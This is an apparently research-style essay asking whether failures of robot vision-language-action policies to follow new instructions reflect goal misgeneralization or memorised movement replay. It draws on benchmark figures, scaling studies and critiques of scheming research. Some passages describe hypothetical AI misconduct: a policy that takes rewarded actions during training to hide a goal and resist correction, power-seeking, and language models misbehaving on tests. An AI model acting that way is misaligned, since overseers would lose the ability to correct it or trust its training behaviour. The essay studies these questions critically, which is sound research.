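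The claim about ambiguous data requires a dataset in which two rules produce the same actions, and a system that has learned the unintended rule. It also holds if the policy is replaying memorized movements, because "make the movement stored for this scene" is an unintended rule. LIBERO-Object is a small and extreme example of such data, but *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a related problem in the large collections used to train general-purpose policies. These collections combine many smaller datasets, each with little variety and often very different from the rest. A policy can then learn to rely on irrelevant features, such as a background that appears in only one dataset.

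Ambiguous data allow an unintended rule but don't guarantee one. Shah and colleagues note that they can't predict from their account which rule training will produce, because that depends on which solutions the network and the training method tend to favor. For example, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both learned from demonstrations of the same ten tasks, but when tested on LIBERO-Object without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as with them, while π0 failed most of the time.

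### Pursuing an unintended goal

If a policy fails because it replays memorized behavior, the failure is not evidence that capable systems pursue unintended goals. A habit directed at a particular object is a borderline case, because a policy that fetches the tomato sauce from anywhere on the table can meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization without representing any outcome.

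In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) drew on published work and interviews with six researchers to assess the evidence for goal misgeneralization in AI systems generally. Hadshar judged this evidence weaker than that for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. All the examples of goal misgeneralization came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems, and none had caused harm. They also did not establish that the systems had learned goals. Victoria Krakovna, an interviewee who worked on Shah and colleagues' paper, said of such a system, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

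VLA failures fill one gap in the evidence on goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it, so the examples are little help in estimating how likely it is in practice. Nobody designed LIBERO to make policies ignore instructions, and the failures appear after ordinary fine-tuning. They are therefore useful evidence about how easily common training methods produce unintended rules, though much weaker evidence that those rules are goals. The best candidate for a learned goal so far is the policy that kept putting bread on the plate, even when the bread started in places its demonstrations had not covered, but usually failed when asked for another food.

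### Protecting a goal or seeking power

Even if a robot did have the goal of fetching tomato sauce, that would not show that it would resist correction. The argument about power-seeking in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* concerns policies that choose behavior by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes they favor. Their goals must also apply over long periods, on large scales or in unprecedented situations. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on only until it has fetched the coffee, and putting a bottle in a basket is a similarly short task.

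To hide a goal during training, a policy would also have to plan ahead. Suppose training rewards one action but the policy's goal favors another. A policy that considers only the next step takes the action its goal favors, and training changes it until it stops. A policy that plans further ahead could take the rewarded action throughout training, keep its goal, and act on it afterward. It would also have to know that it is in training and that its behavior there affects what happens to it later. A policy that replays a movement does none of this, and the experiments on VLAs don't test for any of it.

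Hadshar found the conceptual case for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence weak as of 2023. The conceptual case includes proofs that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps many options open. Those proofs are about systems that choose actions according to some objective, so they give no reason to expect power-seeking from a network that only matches images to stored movements.

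More capable robots may need separate tests. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected a robot policy to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model that large may well contain information about how people train AI systems. However, ScaleVLA uses only the first half of the model's layers and never generates text, and the part that produces movements learns only from demonstrations. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controls robots directly. We can't tell from π0.5's failures with groceries whether such a model would protect a goal, so that would have to be tested on the model itself.

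### Does greater competence help or hurt?

The difference between replay and a wrong goal would matter in practice if technical progress affected them differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that greater competence should reduce capability failures but can also make a policy better at pursuing a wrong goal. Better policies should therefore fetch the right bottle more often if incompetence caused the barbecue-sauce failure, but they might only get better at delivering the tomato sauce if a wrong goal caused it.

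Fang and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because π0.5 is the successor to π0 and is generally more competent. The table shows how both policies performed on new instructions in familiar scenes. The last group involves objects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Group of tasks | Completes the instructed task (π0, π0.5) | Touches the trained task's object (π0, π0.5) | Completes the trained task (π0, π0.5) |
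|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 34.4%, 24.4% | 37.1%, 61.3% | 19.1%, 56.9% |
| Object | 0.0%, 5.8% | 59.4%, 68.8% | 45.0%, 66.8% |
| Long | 1.1%, 15.8% | 83.1%, 58.4% | 63.1%, 50.4% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 2.7%, 6.9% | 72.4%, 74.0% | 52.9%, 69.6% |

In every group, π0.5 was better than π0 at finishing the trained task once it had touched that task's object. In the Spatial group, for example, completions as a share of contacts were 51% for π0 and 93% for π0.5. Averaged over the four groups, π0.5 touched the trained object only slightly more often than π0, but it completed the unrequested task much more often.

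This looks like the effect we'd expect from a wrong goal, but a policy that replays movements would also produce it if its movements became more accurate, because these tests leave the objects where they were in training. Competence can therefore make a failure worse even when the policy has no goal. The results also varied by group, as π0.5 chose the trained object more often than π0 in the Spatial group but less often in the Long group. And the two policies differ in more than competence, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

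Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They paired the same kind of action module with frozen vision-language models of 2 to 552 billion parameters and trained it on the same demonstrations. On LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs its instruction, policies trained on five demonstrations per task succeeded 39.4% of the time with a 2-billion-parameter model and 77.4% with the largest. A larger model evidently helps a policy learn from a few examples which instruction goes with which task.

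They also ran three tests from LIBERO-PRO that changed the objects or the surroundings. The largest model averaged 45.1% success, and no smaller model averaged more than 31.3%. But success did not rise steadily with model size. When the surroundings changed in LIBERO-Goal, the model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 32.6% of the time, two models with 32 billion succeeded 11.6% and 19.2% of the time, and the largest succeeded 47.8% of the time. When the surroundings changed in LIBERO-Object, the largest model did no better than one of the 32-billion models.

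These results support the prediction that scale reduces capability failures. They don't show whether scale worsens goal misgeneralization, because Yu and colleagues did not instruct the policies to do a different task in a familiar scene. In the LIBERO-Object test, a policy whose fixed goal was to complete each scene's trained task would also have scored higher as its skill improved.

Other scaling studies measure how well a policy predicts the actions in recordings held back from training. In *LAP* (2026), a replica of π0.5's design stopped improving and then got worse as its vision-language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, while a version trained with language-based descriptions of actions kept improving. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that more data reduced prediction error more than a larger network did. When the policy was trained on a quarter or less of the 20,000 hours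 of data, its error on the held-back recordings eventually rose, a sign of overfitting. But if a scene reveals its task in the training recordings, it probably does in the held-back ones too, so a policy could predict those actions well without using its instruction.

In a better test, someone would move the bottles in the tomato-sauce scene, instruct small and large policies to fetch the barbecue sauce, and compare what they fetch. If larger policies more often fetched the tomato sauce from its new place, they would be applying their added skill to the wrong task, and replay toward fixed coordinates couldn't explain that. If they more often fetched the barbecue sauce, greater competence would be fixing the failure. Shah and colleagues asked in 2022 for studies of how goal misgeneralization changes with scale, but the VLA studies above don't yet show this.

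### Remedies that could backfire

Demonstrating several tasks in each scene should help whether the policy is replaying a movement or pursuing a wrong goal, because neither a stored movement nor a fixed goal would then fit the data. Remedies that improve only the robot's skill could stop replay but leave a wrong goal in place. For example, developers could move the tomato sauce around between demonstrations so that a memorized movement no longer works. But if every demonstration in that scene still asked for the tomato sauce, the training setup would be a robot counterpart to CoinRun, and the policy might come closer to goal misgeneralization than before.

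Varied training helps when it includes situations in which the intended and unintended goals require different behavior, as one of Shah and colleagues' simulated games shows. An agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present during the 25 steps of each training episode. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this because they included periods in which shields were useless. Shah and colleagues point out that it is difficult to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

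Adding the right tasks may not be enough either. When Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on new tasks in familiar scenes, its success on them depended heavily on how many other tasks it learned at the same time. Ai and colleagues warn that a policy trained naively on very diverse data averages different ways of doing a task. They therefore labeled episodes with information such as speed, quality and mistakes, and sometimes added an image of the next desired state. The resulting policy, π0.7, has only about 5 billion parameters but followed instructions that contradicted patterns in its data. Better-labeled data may therefore matter more than size, although nobody has compared π0.7 and ScaleVLA on the same changed instructions.

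Other remedies change how the action expert learns. *APT* (2026) reports that pretraining it on large datasets improves generalization to new instructions, particularly with unfamiliar kinds of objects and surroundings. *SCAP* (2026) warns that pretraining it on one type of input can make it worse at using images and language together. To prevent this, *SCAP* hides random parts of the images and text during pretraining, which reportedly reduces visual shortcuts. On data like LIBERO-Object, though, this might replace the scene shortcut with the instruction shortcut, because a policy that can't see the image does best by reaching to where the named object usually is.

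### Whether the distinction is misplaced

Hadshar suggests that the distinction between behavioral and "actual" goal misgeneralization may be misplaced. If a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations. This is a reasonable view of harm that has already happened. A diner allergic to tomatoes is equally at risk whether the robot served tomato sauce because of a goal or a stored movement. Similarly, someone deciding whether to use π0.5 in exactly the tested scene needs to know only its failure rate there.

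But safety researchers usually want to predict what a system will do in untested situations, which depends on what produces its behavior. If someone leaves a knife where the tomato sauce used to stand, a policy that replays its movement may pick up the knife, while one that looks for the sauce will leave it alone. A safety measure that works against one could also fail against the other. For example, a barrier might stop a policy that replays its movement but not one that finds a way around.

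People can sometimes make these predictions without looking inside the network. If a policy pursued the same outcome through every change of layout, obstacle and starting position that testers could devise, its internal representations would matter much less for predicting its behavior. Hadshar's objection is therefore strongest for widely tested systems and weak for a policy observed in one unchanged layout, where the competing explanations predict the same behavior.

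Hadshar also argues that systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to be deployed if they lose their capabilities as well. Hadshar's example is an image classifier that learned to call tumors malignant when the photograph included a ruler, and so failed on more varied images. VLAs are a reason for caution about this argument, because a policy will pass if developers test it only on the instructions and scenes from its training, and they may then deploy it without noticing the failure.

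### A robot failure compared to deceptive alignment

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a safety lesson from a different robot failure. Its author, an engineering student at the University of Toronto, spent six weeks training a VLA to do household tasks for Stanford's BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, and the final score was 1.78%.

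Early in the project, the policy predicted the actions in held-out recordings very well, but the robot mostly jittered in place. The policy had learned to use the joint positions and velocities to continue the movement already underway. That works on recordings, where a person has usually already started the arm moving, but the policy had never learned to start a movement itself. Hiding the joint information during training, at first 60% of the time and then less often, fixed this by making the policy rely on the cameras.

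The author sees a parallel with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to serve a goal of its own. In both cases the system looks good by the usual measures and fails in deployment. The author writes that the robot's behavior "wasn't deception in any intentional sense" but that "the structure of the failure is the same".

The failure is good evidence that test scores can mislead and that a network can learn an unintended rule. The comparison with deceptive alignment is much weaker. A deceptively aligned system would behave differently because it detected that training had ended, whereas the BEHAVIOR-1K policy would have jittered during training too if it had controlled the robot. Its scores were good because they measured predictions on recordings instead of actions on a robot. The failure isn't an example of goal misgeneralization either, because a robot that can't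 start moving isn't competently pursuing any goal.

Two other observations in the post are relevant to whether such a policy has goals. After training on 22 tasks, the robot sometimes backed up and tried again after a failed grasp, which no demonstration had shown. Retrying is a sign of persistence, but the author doesn't report how often it happened or whether the robot also retried when there was nothing to grasp. The robot also sometimes carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down. On navigation tasks, it succeeded about 30% of the time when it replanned at every step and averaged the overlapping plans, and 100% of the time when it carried out 50 actions before replanning. The author concludes that the policy did not keep track of where it was in a task. That would make a lasting goal less likely, although averaging incompatible plans could also have caused some of the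 failures.

### What ape language research got wrong

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading too much into behavior of this kind. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and observers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

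Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that attributes too much to the systems. To show the problem with anecdotes, they imagine a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player could be cheating or mistaken, and we can tell which only from a pattern of calls. The robot that grasped at empty air where the salad dressing had been is also a single case, and it proves memorization no better than the barbecue-sauce episode proves a wrong goal.

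Summerfield and colleagues' warning about mentalistic language applies to the probes used on VLAs. Some researchers have concluded that language models know when someone is evaluating them, because the models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from other conversations. Summerfield's group replies that an image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, a probe that decodes "barbecue sauce" from π0.5's activity doesn't show that the policy knows what the person wants and fetches something else anyway.

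Summerfield and colleagues agree that the risks deserve attention, but they argue that the stakes shouldn't influence how researchers judge whether a phenomenon exists. People who think the risks justify acting on weaker evidence can still take precautions while the answer is uncertain.

### Narrow training in language models

Language models show a similar gap between test results and wider behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude on cases resembling a test of misbehavior. The models did better on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better, and nearly eliminated their own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often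 change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

As with VLAs, good results on cases close to the training data don't show which rule the system has learned. The comparison doesn't extend much further, because a narrow change in behavior is not evidence of a hidden goal, and language models learn from far more varied data than a robot policy fine-tuned on ten scenes. Narrow training can also generalize well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too.

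### What to report before calling a failure goal misgeneralization

Before describing a robot failure as goal misgeneralization, researchers should state:

- Which instructions the training data paired with the scene, and how many demonstrations, if any, the unintended rule would have gotten wrong.
- What the designers wanted, and whether the training actually favored it. Shah and colleagues call InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting only a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness.
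- How often the robot did the instructed task, the trained task, something else or nothing, and what it did in comparison trials with no instruction or with other objects named.
- Whether the policy can carry out the new instruction in another scene, and how many demonstrations it needs to learn it in this one.
- Which goal they attribute to the policy, which rule without a goal would predict the same movements, and what the robot did in a test where the two predictions differ.
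- Which changes to the layout, the starting position and the available paths they tried, and whether the goal still predicted the robot's behavior.
- Whether any internal evidence comes from changing the network's activity or only from reading it.

Researchers who have not run a test that separates a goal from a simpler rule can still describe the failure precisely. For π0.5, they could write: "When asked for a different grocery in a familiar scene, with every object in its training position, the policy headed for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of trials."
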